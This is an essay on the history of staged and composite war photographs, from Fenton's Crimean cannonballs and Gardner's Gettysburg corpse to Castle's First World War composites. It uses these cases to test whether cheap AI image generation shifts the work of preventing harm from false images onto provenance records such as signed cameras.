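# Does the history of manipulated war photographs show that cheap forgery moves the safety burden from generation to provenance?

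## The claim and how war photographs can test it

A manipulated war photograph is a picture of armed conflict that misleads viewers because someone arranged the scene, altered the image or attached a false description. Known examples go back to the 1850s. The Metropolitan Museum of Art, in an exhibition on photographic fakery from the 1840s to the early 1990s, found that nearly every kind of digital alteration has a darkroom precedent. Forgery is now far cheaper, because anyone with a phone can use an image generator, an AI model that produces or alters pictures from written instructions, to do what used to require training.

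The safety burden is the work of keeping false images from doing harm, and the question of who has to do it. Some engineers, archivists and technology executives think that cheap forgery means this work can no longer rely on limiting what people make, and must rely on records of where pictures came from. People often cite the history of faked photographs to support this view. Hany Farid's *From the darkroom to generative AI* begins with pictures altered for Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Mussolini, and ends with software that gives everyone the same power.

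### The argument in three steps

1. Forgery becomes cheap. A convincing false photograph once took skill, time and money, and an image generator removes most of the need for them.
2. Limits on making images then stop working. A company can set up a hosted model, which runs on its own servers, to refuse a request or mark its output. A forger can avoid both by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run.
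3. Protection must therefore rest on provenance, the record of where an image came from and what was done to it. Nobody can inspect every picture for signs of forgery, so honest photographers should supply proof of origin and viewers should doubt pictures that lack it.

Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, comes close to all three steps in Communications of the ACM. He expects watermarks (signals hidden in an image that mark it as generated) to catch average users, while skilled users and hostile states run their own systems without them. He thinks software that tries to spot fakes will end up in a race like the centuries-old one between locksmiths and lockpickers. Instead, he proposes a camera that signs its pictures cryptographically. He points out that anyone can produce a file that looks like a doctoral certificate, but it is worth nothing until a university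 signs it.

*Authenticated Attributes* (2024), from the Stanford research group Starling Lab, argues that the burden of proof should shift because AI is cheap and investigations are expensive. Farid has agreed with the premise about cost. In a New York Times exchange reprinted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026), he said yes when a student suggested that deepfakes are cheap and fast to make but costly and hard to detect. Debunking also tends to come late. Poynter (2026) describes an altered picture of an arrested protester that the White House shared in January; millions of people had seen it before several news outlets debunked it.

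In a post quoted in TechRadar's *AI Slop won in 2025*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, concludes that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise make "certifying reality itself" a priority in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report. They still want the companies behind image generators to mark what their systems produce, so they accept much of step 3 without agreeing with step 2 that measures at the generator have stopped working.

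Generation control is any limit on making false images, such as scarce skill, a ban on cameras or a generator that refuses a request. People wanted such limits long before AI. Domus' *Should we really be afraid of deepfakes?* reports that in 1911 tourists in Washington could buy fake photographs of themselves beside President Taft, and that alarm among officials led to an unsuccessful proposal to ban manipulating photographs without consent. Distribution control is any limit on spreading an image, such as military censorship, an editor's refusal or a platform's removal.

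### What the argument takes for granted

The conclusion follows only if the skill and cost required for forgery protected people in the past. In *Hello, you're here because you said AI image editing was just like* Photoshop, an article for The Verge, Jess Weatherbed states this premise explicitly, writing that manipulation was rare for most of photography's history because it was hard, and so people had no reason to inspect every picture. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) disputes this history in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. He finds that faking was widespread, and perhaps the usual practice in some periods and genres. His remark that most deepfakes look poor is much less true now than in 2023, but his historical point does not depend on it.

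The difficulty of forgery is also a weak safeguard in wartime. Farid says that only a small number of sophisticated organisations could once produce convincing fakes. Governments, armies and large newspapers are such organisations, and war gives them motives to deceive, so a safeguard that stops pranksters may not stop them.

A second premise is that provenance can take on the safety burden. Young and colleagues warn that a valid record does not prove the content true, and that viewers must still trust whoever signed it. They also worry that the public may come to dismiss genuine pictures that have no record. This would add to the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe the dividend as a trade of documented reality for permanent doubt.

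The last premise is that scarce skill or good records kept false pictures in check, but the argument leaves out other possible explanations. Domus attributes the force of a picture mainly to who spreads it and in what setting. Habgood-Coote gives much of the credit to professional norms, under which a news photographer who manipulates a picture is a cheat. If they are right, cheap forgery might move the safety burden to editors and platforms instead of provenance.

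### From negative to printed page

In a film or glass-plate camera, light from the scene falls on a layer of silver salts. A chemical developer turns the salts that light has struck into dark metallic silver, so the brightest parts of the scene come out darkest. A second bath dissolves the remaining salts, leaving the negative. To make a print, the photographer shines light through the negative onto sensitive paper, which reverses the tones again. The photographer can make many prints from the same negative.

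A forger can intervene throughout the making of a photograph. He can arrange the scene before exposure, then scratch or paint the negative. In *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* (DJangi, 2024), the art historian Tanya Sheehan explains that a forger in the darkroom can expose a negative twice, or cut up several negatives and recombine them. He can also paste and paint on finished prints, then photograph the result to make a new negative.

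Newspapers added another stage of copying. Habgood-Coote recounts that between the 1840s and the 1880s, most photographs in the illustrated press were artists' handmade copies, many with embellishments. The half-tone process then let presses print greys in plain black ink by breaking a photograph into dots of different sizes, but printers kept adjusting pictures by hand. Readers saw a copy of a copy, so anyone who doubted a picture had to get back to the print, and preferably to the negative. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Sam Gregory (2026) recalls that people used to check photographs against the negative, and Apple (2026) borrows the idea by likening its new signed photographs to a digital negative.

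An image generator can make a picture without a scene to photograph. Its developers train it on a vast number of pictures with descriptions, adjusting its internal numbers until it can produce pictures that fit a description. In one common design, the diffusion model, developers add random noise to the training pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's words, until an image is left. Because no light has travelled from a soldier or a burning tank to a sensor, there is no negative for an investigator to ask for. But when someone uses a generator to edit an existing photograph, the unedited version may survive.

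### Five ways to mislead, and what each costs

Staging means arranging a scene before the camera and presenting it as found. A false caption gives an unaltered photograph the wrong place, date or event. Retouching alters a negative, print or digital file after exposure. Excision, the removal of a person or object, is often done by retouching. A composite combines several photographs into one picture, and full generation means making an entire picture with an image generator.

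The ranking below runs from 1 (cheapest) to 5 (most expensive). It is a rough judgement about typical cases, and staging varies especially widely, from moving one object to hiring a cast.

| Kind | What the forger needs | Rank before image generators | Rank with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caption | A genuine picture and a sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Staging | A location, people or props, a camera | 2 | 5 |
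| Retouching | A negative, print or file; a trained hand; time | 3 | 2 (tied) |
| Composite | Several photographs that match in light and angle; skilled joining; time | 4 | 2 (tied) |
| Full generation | Formerly, a studio able to paint or render a whole scene; now, a written instruction | 5 | 2 (tied) |

Composites show most clearly how much work image generators have removed. Habgood-Coote describes how Eugène Appert, a Paris portrait photographer, manufactured atrocity scenes in 1871 to discredit the Commune, the city's defeated revolutionary government. Appert photographed the streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of known Communards, stuck the figures onto the backgrounds and painted over the joins. Photoshop made this tidier, but it still took work. Weatherbed imagines a forger who wants to make someone look like a drug user. The forger has to find pictures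 of drug equipment in the right light and at the right angle, cut them out, blend them in and add shadows, using software that costs $263.88 a year. One of Weatherbed's colleagues got the same result on a Google phone by tapping part of a photograph and typing what he wanted there. PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* (2024) lists skill, time and money as the old barriers, but notes that a determined forger could get around the cost.

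False captions, in the top row of the table, are awkward for the argument because they never took rare skill to produce, so a shortage of skill never guarded against them. Baquero acknowledges that propagandists relied on them long before AI, and they remain effective. Starling Lab mentions a picture of protesting Dutch farmers that people shared in 2022 and that Reuters traced to 2019. A dependable record of date and place would quickly expose such a picture, but it wouldn't expose staging, since a photograph of actors pretending to die can carry a camera's valid signature. Farid, in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, accepts that marking pictures at the source separates human recordings from generated ones but doesn't establish whether they are truthful.

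### Putting a case to the test

To test the claim with a case, we need to know five things: what the fake cost to make, who made it, who exposed it, how they exposed it, and who carried the safety burden afterwards. Librarians have documented one fake so well that it makes a convenient trial case. It shows General Ulysses S. Grant, the Union commander in the American Civil War, on horseback before his troops at City Point, Virginia.

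The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *General Ulysses Grant at City Point* describes a composite photograph made from negatives of 1864. The head comes from an informal portrait of Grant, the rider's body belongs to another Union general, Alexander McDowell McCook, and the troops are Confederate prisoners in a camp. Levin Corbin Handy, a nephew of the war photographer Mathew Brady, assembled the picture in about 1902, long after Grant's death. The forgery therefore required darkroom skill and access to old photographs.

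Kathryn Blackwell, a reading room assistant at the Library of Congress, was refiling the print in 2007 when, as DJangi tells it, she felt that something was off. The Library's *Solving a Civil War Photograph Mystery* points out that the head meets the body at an odd angle. Staff then settled the matter with other pictures from the Library's collections. The burden of checking the print fell on an archive, which passed some of it on to viewers with a guide that teaches them to question what they see.

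Provenance, in the archivist's sense of a photograph's known history, worked well here. But it helped only after someone had become suspicious, and it worked because Handy's sources had survived. An image generator could produce a picture of Grant on horseback with no such sources to find. Demanding the negative would not have stopped Handy either, because his picture is a print from a glass negative, even though the scene it shows never took place.

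The argument gains support if fakes were few when they were hard to make, if harm grew as they became easier to make, and if fakes were exposed mainly through records of origin. It loses support if easily made deceptions did great harm all along, or if it was mostly censors, editors and eyewitnesses who stopped false pictures.

### The fakes nobody caught

More than a century passed before Blackwell doubted Handy's print. Other fakes may still be undetected, and some will never be caught. Farid says that forensic analysis cannot tell a flawless fake from a real photograph, and that a lack of visible tampering does not prove a picture genuine. The history of manipulated photographs therefore mainly covers the fakes that someone caught.

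This selection tends to make exposure look more reliable than it was, and forgery less common. Clumsy fakes are caught more often than good ones, and famous pictures get more scrutiny than obscure ones. An investigator can identify the parts of a composite if its sources survive, but staging leaves no mark on the negative and may be revealed only by a witness or a second frame from the same roll. A handful of successful fakes is enough to refute the idea that scarce skill kept fakery out of war reporting, but known cases cannot support Weatherbed's claim that manipulation was rare without some idea of how many fakes went unnoticed.

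We also have no comparable history in which forgery stayed difficult. Image generators arrived after camera phones and social media had already made pictures quick to take and easy to spread, so a rise in harm could come from any of these changes. Comparing easy and laborious deceptions within the same war helps a little. If false captions misled the public as badly as composites did when composites took days to make, then the ease of forgery explains less of the harm than the argument requires. But this comparison requires evidence of what viewers believed, which is thin for older pictures. Appert's scenes sold widely as prints and postcards, yet Habgood-Coote finds it unclear whether buyers took them for genuine photographs.

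## Staged war photographs from Crimea to Spain

Unlike Handy's composite of Grant, a staged picture takes no more darkroom skill than an ordinary photograph, and photographers began rearranging battlefields almost as soon as they reached them. Critics have called four famous war pictures staged. There is strong evidence that Roger Fenton's road in Crimea and Alexander Gardner's dead soldier at Gettysburg were rearranged. Historians still argue about Robert Capa's falling militiaman in Spain, but the accusation that Joe Rosenthal staged his photograph of the flag raising on Iwo Jima was wrong.

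### Fenton's cannonballs

Roger Fenton landed at Balaklava in March 1855 to photograph the Crimean War, in which Britain and its allies fought Russia. According to Tate's *A terrible beauty Roger Fenton*, he brought a wine merchant's van converted into a darkroom, five large cameras and 700 glass plates. For each picture he had to coat a plate with collodion (guncotton dissolved in alcohol and ether), make it light-sensitive with silver nitrate, expose it, and develop it while it was still damp. In English weather he had about ten minutes to do this. In the Crimean heat the plates spotted and streaked easily.

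Early in April a friend showed Fenton a ravine that the soldiers called the Valley of Death. In a letter to his wife, which De Montfort University has published, he wrote that shot and shell lay "in a stream" along the bottom. He returned with his van on 23 April, came under fire, and settled for a spot about 100 yards short of the one he wanted. In an hour and a half he took what he called two good pictures, both from the same tripod position. In one, the road is bare and the cannonballs lie in the ditch beside it. The other, which became famous, also shows cannonballs all over the road.

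The German art historian Ulrich Keller argued that Fenton had the cannonballs moved onto the road to improve the picture, and Susan Sontag repeated this as fact in *Regarding the Pain of Others*. The filmmaker Errol Morris asked how either could tell which plate came first. If the littered road came first, soldiers might have cleared it between the two exposures to reuse the ammunition, and Fenton would have staged nothing. The Public Domain Review's *Of Chickens, Eggs, and Cannonballs* recounts that the historians Morris interviewed for a 2007 essay split evenly on the question.

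Morris took borrowed cannonballs to the valley, hoping to work out the time of each photograph from the angle of the shadows, but the method failed. Dennis Purcell, an optical engineer, found the order by switching between the two images on a computer and comparing the hillside instead of the cannonballs. Five small stones on the left slope sit lower in the photograph with cannonballs on the road. People walking on a slope dislodge stones, which roll downhill, so the photograph of the bare road came first and the cannonballs ended up there later.

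This is good evidence because it depends on gravity, not on a judgment of Fenton's character. It rules out the story that soldiers cleared the road. But it doesn't show who moved the balls or why, and Morris told Lawrence Weschler (2012), in *Errol Morris, Forensic Epistemologist*, that he was unsure what the order of the photographs implied about Fenton's purpose. Soldiers might have thrown the balls down onto the road to collect them for reuse. The Musée d'Orsay has doubted that Fenton could have moved them himself with shells coming in. The Public Domain Review considers staging extremely likely, but wonders whether Fenton had seen the road covered earlier and was restoring it. His letter can't settle that, because it describes the hollow in general and he photographed a different stretch from the one he had chosen.

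The Royal Collection Trust's *Valley of the Shadow of Death* takes the two views as a sign that Fenton rearranged the scene for one of them. If Fenton meant to deceive viewers, he did little to hide it. Morris points out that he kept both plates, gave them the same title and exhibited both, sometimes side by side.

The title "The Valley of the Shadow of Death" may have misled more people than moving the cannonballs did. Thomas Agnew, the dealer who showed the pictures in London, took the words from Psalm 23. Tennyson had already used them in his poem about the Charge of the Light Brigade, which took place in another valley several miles away. Morris says that a photograph's caption generally has far more influence than a decision to move a cannonball.

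### The dead soldier at Devil's Den

Gardner, who ran a gallery in Washington, reached Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, on 5 July 1863, two days after the American Civil War battle there ended. The next day, near a mass of boulders called Devil's Den, he and his assistant Timothy O'Sullivan found the body of a young Confederate soldier. Scott Fink, writing for HistoryNet, counts six exposures of him. The photographers made four where he lay, then moved him to a stone wall between two boulders and made two more.

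They staged the second scene by putting a knapsack under the soldier's head and leaning a musket against the wall. MoMA's *Home of a Rebel Sharpshooter, Gettysburg* adds that Gardner turned the face towards the camera and used his own rifle. In *The true story behind the Gettysburg sharpshooter*, Bruce Bustard, a curator at the US National Archives, says only that the gun was probably a prop and unlikely to have been used by a sharpshooter. William Frassanito, the historian who later reconstructed the episode, thought the whole series took about an hour.

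Gardner then wrote a story to go with the picture and published it after the war in his *Photographic Sketch Book*. The American Battlefield Trust's *The Home of a Rebel Sharpshooter, Gettysburg* reprints the text. Gardner wrote that the soldier had built the wall himself and picked off Union officers from behind it, until a shell fragment struck his head and he lay down on his blanket to die. Gardner claimed to have returned on 19 November and found the skeleton still in uniform, with the rusted musket against the rock. Bustard dismisses this as impossible because nobody would have left a body unburied there for months, and relic hunters would have taken the gun.

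Readers of the *Sketch Book* could have caught Gardner. Visual Culture of the American Civil War's *Home of a Rebel Sharpshooter, Gettysburg* notes that the picture is plate 41 and that plate 40 shows what looks like the same body. It is the same man, photographed where he first lay. In the caption to plate 40, reproduced in Seeing the Civil War's *A Sharpshooters Last Sleep, Gettysburg, Pennsylvania*, Gardner wrote that a burial party had found the soldier "lying as he fell when struck by the bullet". For plate 41, he attributed the man's death to a shell.

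No one pointed this out in print for nearly a century. In October 1961 Frederic Ray, an illustrator for the magazine *Civil War Times*, published a short article, "The Case of the Rearranged Corpse". In 1975 Frassanito published *Gettysburg: A Journey in Time*, for which he compared the photographs with the modern battlefield. He found where the body first lay, worked out the order of the exposures and estimated that the photographers had moved the soldier 40 yards. The estimate later rose to 72 yards, which Battle of Gettysburg Cyclorama's *Home of a Rebel Sharpshooter* also gives.

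Richard Pougher disputed Frassanito's reconstruction in 1988 after studying the uniforms. Ten years later the artist James Groves argued that the photographers took the pictures at the wall first and then moved the body downhill. Groves relied on a Union artillery captain, Augustus Martin, who said in 1899 that he had seen a dead Confederate behind a stone wall just after the battle. Fink replies that Gardner's picture and story were well known by 1899, and that Martin may have shaped his account to fit them. Most experts side with Frassanito. The dispute hardly matters for judging Gardner, because even if Groves is right, somebody moved a corpse between pictures and Gardner published both as found.

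The picture cannot have changed the course of the war, which was over by the time the *Sketch Book* appeared. The families of the missing had the most reason to complain. Gardner ended his caption by imagining a mother still waiting for her son, and in 1911 relatives of a Virginian named Andrew Hoge claimed the dead man as theirs, though Hoge's regiment had been nowhere near Devil's Den. Fink believes, from regimental records and a striking resemblance, that the soldier was John Rutherford Ash of the 2nd Georgia Infantry, but accepts that this may never be proved.

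Gardner's rivals and contemporaries also staged photographs. Mathew Brady, his former employer, reached Gettysburg in mid-July, after the dead had been buried, so he had an assistant pose as a corpse. Fink finds the results unconvincing. Yet Brady's Gettysburg views reached *Harper's Weekly* that August, two years before Gardner's did, and won most of the recognition. In India, the photographer Felice Beato spread human bones around a courtyard for a picture of the 1857 rebellion. The Library of Congress' *The Case of Confused Identity* describes two photographs in the *Sketch Book* of the same group of dead soldiers, whom Gardner labelled first as Confederate and then as Union, a deception that didn't require moving the bodies.

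These cases go against the idea that difficulty kept early photographers honest. Photography itself was difficult and expensive, which limited how many people could stage a war scene. But once a photographer had hauled a darkroom to a battlefield, a lie took only another hour's work or a few sentences. The professional rules that Habgood-Coote credits with keeping news photographers honest could not restrain Fenton or Gardner, because photojournalism hardly existed yet.

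### Capa's militiaman

By the 1930s photographers had small cameras and roll film, and editors expected pictures of the fighting itself. Some photographers had already faked such pictures, including Ivor Castle, who staged attacks during the First World War. Capa's "Falling Soldier", from the first months of the Spanish Civil War, seems to show a militiaman toppling backwards on a bare hillside as a bullet hits him, a moment Fenton and Gardner could never capture.

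For years the accepted account was that Capa took *The Falling Soldier* at Cerro Muriano, near Córdoba, on 5 September 1936, and that it showed Federico Borrell García, an anarchist who died there that day. *Truth in the Making* (The Volunteer, 2010) reports that in July 2009 a Barcelona newspaper placed the hillside near Espejo, some 50 kilometres to the south, which would mean that the man is not Borrell.

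José Manuel Susperregui, who teaches communication at the University of the Basque Country, used the scenery to work out where Capa took *The Falling Soldier*. The NZ Herald reports that he pieced together the landscape shared by the backgrounds of a series of Capa's pictures and matched it to Llano de Banda, a stretch of country outside Espejo that the newspaper places 40 kilometres from Cerro Muriano. He had many pictures to compare. *About the location of The falling soldier and other considerations*, a later Spanish study of the site, cites a count of about 40 photographs that Capa and his partner Gerda Taro took that afternoon.

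Other details also raised suspicion. The French magazine *Vu*, which first published the picture in September 1936, printed it with a photograph of a second man falling on what looks like the same patch of ground, and neither picture shows a body lying there. Capa's accounts also varied. Caroline Angus notes in *This Week In Spanish Civil War History Extra* that he blamed a sniper once and a machine gun another time. He might have been covering up a fake, or misremembering or embellishing a real event.

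Capa's biographer, Richard Whelan, made the main defence of the photograph. He argued that the militiamen had been acting for the camera when real gunfire killed one of them. Whelan also showed the picture to a homicide detective, who thought the man's hand was curled too limply for someone deliberately breaking a fall. Placing the scene at Espejo discredits the identification of the man as Borrell, but it doesn't by itself rule out a real bullet.

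Susperregui thinks other evidence shows that Capa's photograph was staged. After seven more years of research, he told Worldcrunch that he had found the exact spot where it was taken and that no militiaman died at Espejo that day. He has since declared the staging proved beyond doubt. He complains that Magnum, the agency Capa co-founded, stays silent, while the International Center of Photography, which holds Capa's archive, keeps replying that more research is needed.

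The case for Espejo is strong because anyone who goes there can compare the hills with those in the photograph. The case for staging is weaker, though still stronger than the case against it, because it relies on the absence of a recorded death among irregular militias, whose records may have gaps. The frames before and after would probably settle the matter by showing whether the man got up, but the original negative is lost.

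### The flag on Iwo Jima

Morris's list of famous war photographs that people have called posed also includes Rosenthal's picture of six men raising a flag on Mount Suribachi, whom the public long believed to be five marines and a navy man. Rosenthal, an Associated Press photographer, took it on 23 February 1945 during the American assault on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima. Marines had already raised a smaller flag on the summit that morning, and Rosenthal photographed the raising of a larger replacement.

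The charge of staging grew out of a misunderstanding. After the flag was up, Rosenthal gathered a crowd of marines beneath it and photographed them cheering. Some days later someone asked him whether he had posed his picture. He had not yet seen the flag-raising photograph that was on front pages at home, so he assumed the question was about the group portrait and said yes. A *Time* correspondent passed the story on, and the magazine's radio programme broadcast it.

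Bill Genaust, a marine cameraman standing near Rosenthal, filmed the whole event. In the film the men raise the flag in one quick movement, without stopping for a photographer, and Rosenthal's picture matches an instant of it. The method that had exposed Gardner's staging, comparing frames, showed that Rosenthal had not staged his picture. The rumour continued anyway, and he spent much of his life denying it.

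### What a signed record would have caught

Suppose each of these photographers had owned a camera that marked every picture with the time, the camera's location, and a cryptographic signature that would reveal any later change. It would have helped much more in some cases than in others.

| Photograph | What signed time and place would have settled | What would have stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 1855 | Which plate came first | Who moved the cannonballs, and why |
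| Gardner, 1863 | The date, the order of the six exposures and where the camera stood for each | Whose rifle it was, what kind of soldier he was and how he died |
| Capa, 1936 | The day, and whether the hillside was at Espejo or Cerro Muriano | Whether a bullet hit the man |
| Rosenthal, 1945 | The time and the summit, which nobody disputed | Whether he had posed the marines |

Gardner's picture is the most instructive. Satellite positioning in open country is usually accurate to within a few metres, enough to distinguish two places 72 yards (about 66 metres) apart. Anyone with all six records could have seen that the camera photographed the same body in both places on the same day. Groves and Frassanito would have had no reason to disagree about this, and the signatures might have established that O'Sullivan, not Gardner, worked the camera.

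On its own, as most people have seen it, the plate at the wall would have a valid provenance record. The record would correctly show that a camera made this exposure at Devil's Den on 6 July 1863, three days after the battle, and that nobody had altered it since. This would have made Gardner's story more believable. The record would not show that the photographers had moved the body from the hillside, because they did so before making the exposure. Nor would it contradict Gardner's account of the November visit. He offered no photograph from that visit, and a sceptic could at most have asked why there wasn't one.

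A signature also identifies the maker, but that would have added little here, because Fenton, Gardner and Capa put their names to their pictures, and their names helped to sell them. Gardner even published the evidence of his staging on the neighbouring plate, where it went unnoticed until Ray compared the two.

Checking therefore fell to an illustrator, a few historians, an engineer and a filmmaker, decades or more after the pictures had had their effect. At Gettysburg it eventually passed to the park, which put up a sign at the wall telling visitors that the photographers brought the body there and placed the rifle beside it. The Historical Marker Database's *Confederate Sharpshooter?* preserves the text. Almost all of these investigators depended on spare frames that the photographer had kept. If Gardner had taken only one picture at the wall, a signing camera would have authenticated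 it, and Frassanito would have had no second picture to take to the battlefield. To expose staging, signed records would have to include the pictures a photographer chooses not to publish, and someone would need the right to see them.

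## Composite battle pictures of the First World War

During the First World War, the British army decided who could carry a camera on its part of the Western Front. Censors inspected the negatives before any newspaper got a print, so officials could see even the pictures that photographers kept back. Fenton and Gardner had worked under no such system. Yet some of the most famous faked battle pictures of the war came from the few men permitted to photograph it.

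### Who could photograph the front

In 1914 Lord Kitchener, Britain's war minister, barred civilian photographers from the area around the army in France and threatened to court-martial any serviceman caught with a camera. The ban was hard to enforce. Hilary Roberts (2014), in *Photography*, describes commanding officers who let a man keep his camera to record the unit, and illustrated papers that offered prizes for soldiers' snapshots. The prizes attracted manipulated pictures, and the papers also received genuine ones that the army would rather have suppressed, such as snapshots of the 1914 Christmas truce.

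So an order of 20 March 1915 effectively banned cameras among Canadian troops, as Laura Brandon notes in *Double Exposure* (2014). The men had to send their cameras home with no film inside, Stokes says in Legion Magazine's *Historian Carla-Jean Stokes on the man who photographed Vimy Ridge*. After April, British units could have only one camera each.

Brandon blames the ban for the lack of photographs of the Second Battle of Ypres, where the Canadians suffered 6,000 casualties in four days that spring and the Germans attacked them with poison gas. Newspapers made do with drawings, maps and pictures that foreign papers had already printed, according to Stokes (2017), in *Beyond the 'Taking of Vimy Ridge'*. But readers wanted to see the fighting. Granatstein (2026), in *Photo Ops*, explains that the authorities gave way and appointed official photographers, on condition that censors checked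 their work.

For most of the war Britain had two official photographers to cover sixty divisions. Canada had three in all, and the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian Official War Photography* (2014) credits them with nearly 8,000 pictures. The three worked for the Canadian War Records Office, which Max Aitken, a Canadian newspaper owner living in London, had set up in January 1916. Aitken became Lord Beaverbrook in 1917, and historians usually use that name even when describing his earlier work.

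Stokes (2023), in *Over the Top*, describes how pictures reached the newspapers. A censor in the field vetted the glass negative, and Beaverbrook's staff then numbered it and wrote a caption. War Office censors checked the picture and caption before a press agency passed both on, usually within a few days.

The number and caption formed an official provenance record. But the people who kept it also wanted to raise the profile of Canadian soldiers, and the camera ban had left few pictures that might have contradicted them.

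### A battle at the training school

Ivor Castle, who had run the photographic department of the *Daily Mirror*, became Canada's second official photographer in August 1916. That October he photographed Canadians training behind the lines at Saint-Pol-sur-Ternoise. His four pictures show men fixing bayonets in a trench, men scrambling out of it, the last two men leaving it, and a line of soldiers charging towards the camera.

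The soldiers carried practice rifles with canvas covers over the breech, where the cartridge goes in. No one would have gone into battle like that, so the covers had to be removed from the pictures. Martyn Jolly (2003), in *Composite Propaganda Photographs during the First World War*, says that Castle's pictures were simply cropped. According to Stokes, however, someone retouched the picture of men fixing bayonets, replacing the covers with ordinary breeches and drawing in new hands. Stokes says cropping was enough only in *The Last Over the Top*, where it cut off a rifle and left the picture oddly framed. The printers then added shell bursts from other negatives, which Jolly thinks Castle probably took at a nearby trench-mortar school.

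The disguise had flaws. In 1916 the *Illustrated War News* printed a version of *The Last Over the Top* with the cover still on the rifle. In another picture, the man at the top of the trench is thumbing his nose, by one account at Castle for photographing an exercise. The *Daily Mirror* cropped out his hand, two other publications painted over it, and *The War Illustrated* told readers he was mocking the Germans.

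On 16 October 1916 the *Daily Mirror* put two of the pictures on its front page as a Canadian charge on the Somme, and reported that many of the men had laughed as they climbed out of the trench. In December Beaverbrook's office exhibited the series at the Grafton Galleries in London. The catalogue described the charge as the first wave of the 20th Battalion at Courcelette, a village that the Canadians had captured in September, before Castle took the picture. It also claimed that a German shell fragment had killed the man sprawled across the parapet in *The Last Over the Top*. Castle showed visitors round the exhibition, and in an article about photographing men as they went over the top he assured readers that "Nothing, of course, can be arranged."

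After that, the pictures needed only new captions and no more darkroom work. In April 1917 the *Daily Mirror* ran one beside its report on the Battle of Vimy Ridge, although it kept the Somme label. Later that year, with news of Passchendaele, the French paper *Le Miroir* printed the same picture and a Glasgow paper printed two of the others. When the exhibition reached New York in 1918, reporters wrote that a machine gun had killed all the men a minute after Castle photographed them, and that mothers had recognised their sons and bought prints. Stokes questions these stories. If any are true, grieving women bought a picture of a training exercise believing it showed their son's last moments. The skilled forgery was done only once, but the false captions took almost no effort and kept getting worse for two years.

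Other photographers knew about the deception early on. Roberts quotes a complaint from December 1916 by Ernest Brooks, a British official photographer, that Castle had posed his pictures when official photographers had strict instructions not to. But according to the Australian war correspondent Charles Bean, Brooks had himself staged a scene at Gallipoli by dressing a Turkish prisoner in branches, standing two army bakers with bayonets beside him and passing him off as a captured sniper. Ordinary soldiers knew about the deception too. In some units, the men asked William Rider-Rider, who became Canada's third official photographer in 1917, whether he was another faker.

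The truth came out in May 1971, when Rider-Rider told his story to an archivist, Peter Robertson. Rider-Rider had not been at Saint-Pol and was repeating what one of Castle's assistants had told him. But the glass negatives had survived, so Robertson could compare them with the prints. Brandon describes one negative in which there is no smoke and a soldier's rifle still has its canvas cover. As with Handy's portrait of Grant, the source pictures proved the manipulation, but no one checked them until Rider-Rider told his story.

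People kept using the pictures after the manipulation was exposed. In 2017 Stokes found one in marketing for the centenary of Vimy Ridge. The First World War Poetry Digital Archive's *Photography during the First World War* (2024) now attaches a correction to its copy, explaining that the scene was a training exercise.

### The bodies at Vimy Ridge

Castle photographed the 29th Battalion walking across the battlefield at Vimy Ridge in April 1917, and the *Illustrated War News* printed the picture on 25 April. The version shown at the Grafton Galleries in July was about six metres wide and three high, with dead soldiers in the foreground and shells bursting across the sky. Brandon traces this version to three battlefield negatives and notes that the bodies are too large relative to the men walking behind them.

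Visitors received no hint of this. The Canadian War Records Office's *Catalogue of the Canadian Official War Photographs Second Exhibition* (1917) called the picture the largest photograph in the world and said that the official photographer had taken it in No Man's Land during the attack. Anyone who had kept the April newspaper could have seen that the bodies had been added. Stokes has since found the same shell burst in different scenes by Castle and says that the July exhibition included many other composites.

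Beaverbrook rejected some kinds of fakes. *Fake Photographs* (Jolly, 2003) recounts that he dismissed a film cameraman, Lieutenant Bovill, whose faking was so obvious that the footage was useless. In February 1917 Beaverbrook learned that the army was helping a small film company shoot mock battles at Aldershot in England. He asked the War Office to withdraw the army's help and seize the film, because "faked" films would expose the official ones to attack by German propagandists. Yet the official film *Battle of the Somme* began its attack sequence with two staged shots.

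Control over distribution stopped some fakes. Roberts describes how Hilton Girdwood, an official photographer to the Indian troops in France, staged scenes of them "in action". The controversy drew in two government departments, and few people saw his work during the war. In January 1918 the army's photograph section rejected a picture of a dog supposedly guarding its master's kit in the snow, because any soldier in a fighting unit would know it was a fake. This safeguard was limited because the censors were protecting the army from ridicule by people who knew the front, and most visitors to the Grafton Galleries had never been there.

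### Hurley and Bean

Bean, Australia's official correspondent and later its official war historian, was the person most determined to keep fakes out of the record. The Australian War Memorial's *Captured in colour* quotes him describing photographs as "sacred records". Throughout 1916 he asked in vain for permission to take his own on the Western Front. In mid-1917, after much lobbying, he obtained two Australian photographers, Hubert Wilkins and Frank Hurley.

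Hurley was already famous for photographing Ernest Shackleton's Antarctic expedition, and he had made composites from his Antarctic negatives. Bean assigned Wilkins to the historical record and Hurley to publicity. In *Australian First World War Photography*, Jolly (1999) traces the quarrel that followed between Bean and Hurley through their diaries.

On 26 September 1917, during the fighting around Ypres, Hurley and Wilkins tried to photograph exploding shells. Hurley sheltered in a dugout and repeatedly ran out to take a picture. That evening he told Bean that he could not get the effects he wanted without combining negatives. Bean noted that Hurley wanted to add a shell burst made by trench mortars at Saint-Pol, where Castle had faked his charge. Bean could see Hurley's point, since Hurley had nearly died a dozen times without getting his pictures, but he refused and wrote that Australia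 did not want to rival the Canadians in this.

By 1 October Bean had persuaded headquarters to forbid both composites and posed pictures. Hurley submitted his resignation the next day. He thought the ban was unfair to the soldiers because it left so much of what they did unseen, and he also wanted to beat the Canadians, whose pictures had been a great advertisement for them. He kept working, and on 3 October he went to photograph General Birdwood's staff. Birdwood promised to settle the dispute, and by 6 October Hurley had permission to show six composites, so he withdrew his resignation.

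Hurley was in a strong bargaining position. He was a celebrity, and at about this time Beaverbrook asked him to make composites for the Canadians. Jolly suggests that the offer may have emboldened him to threaten to leave.

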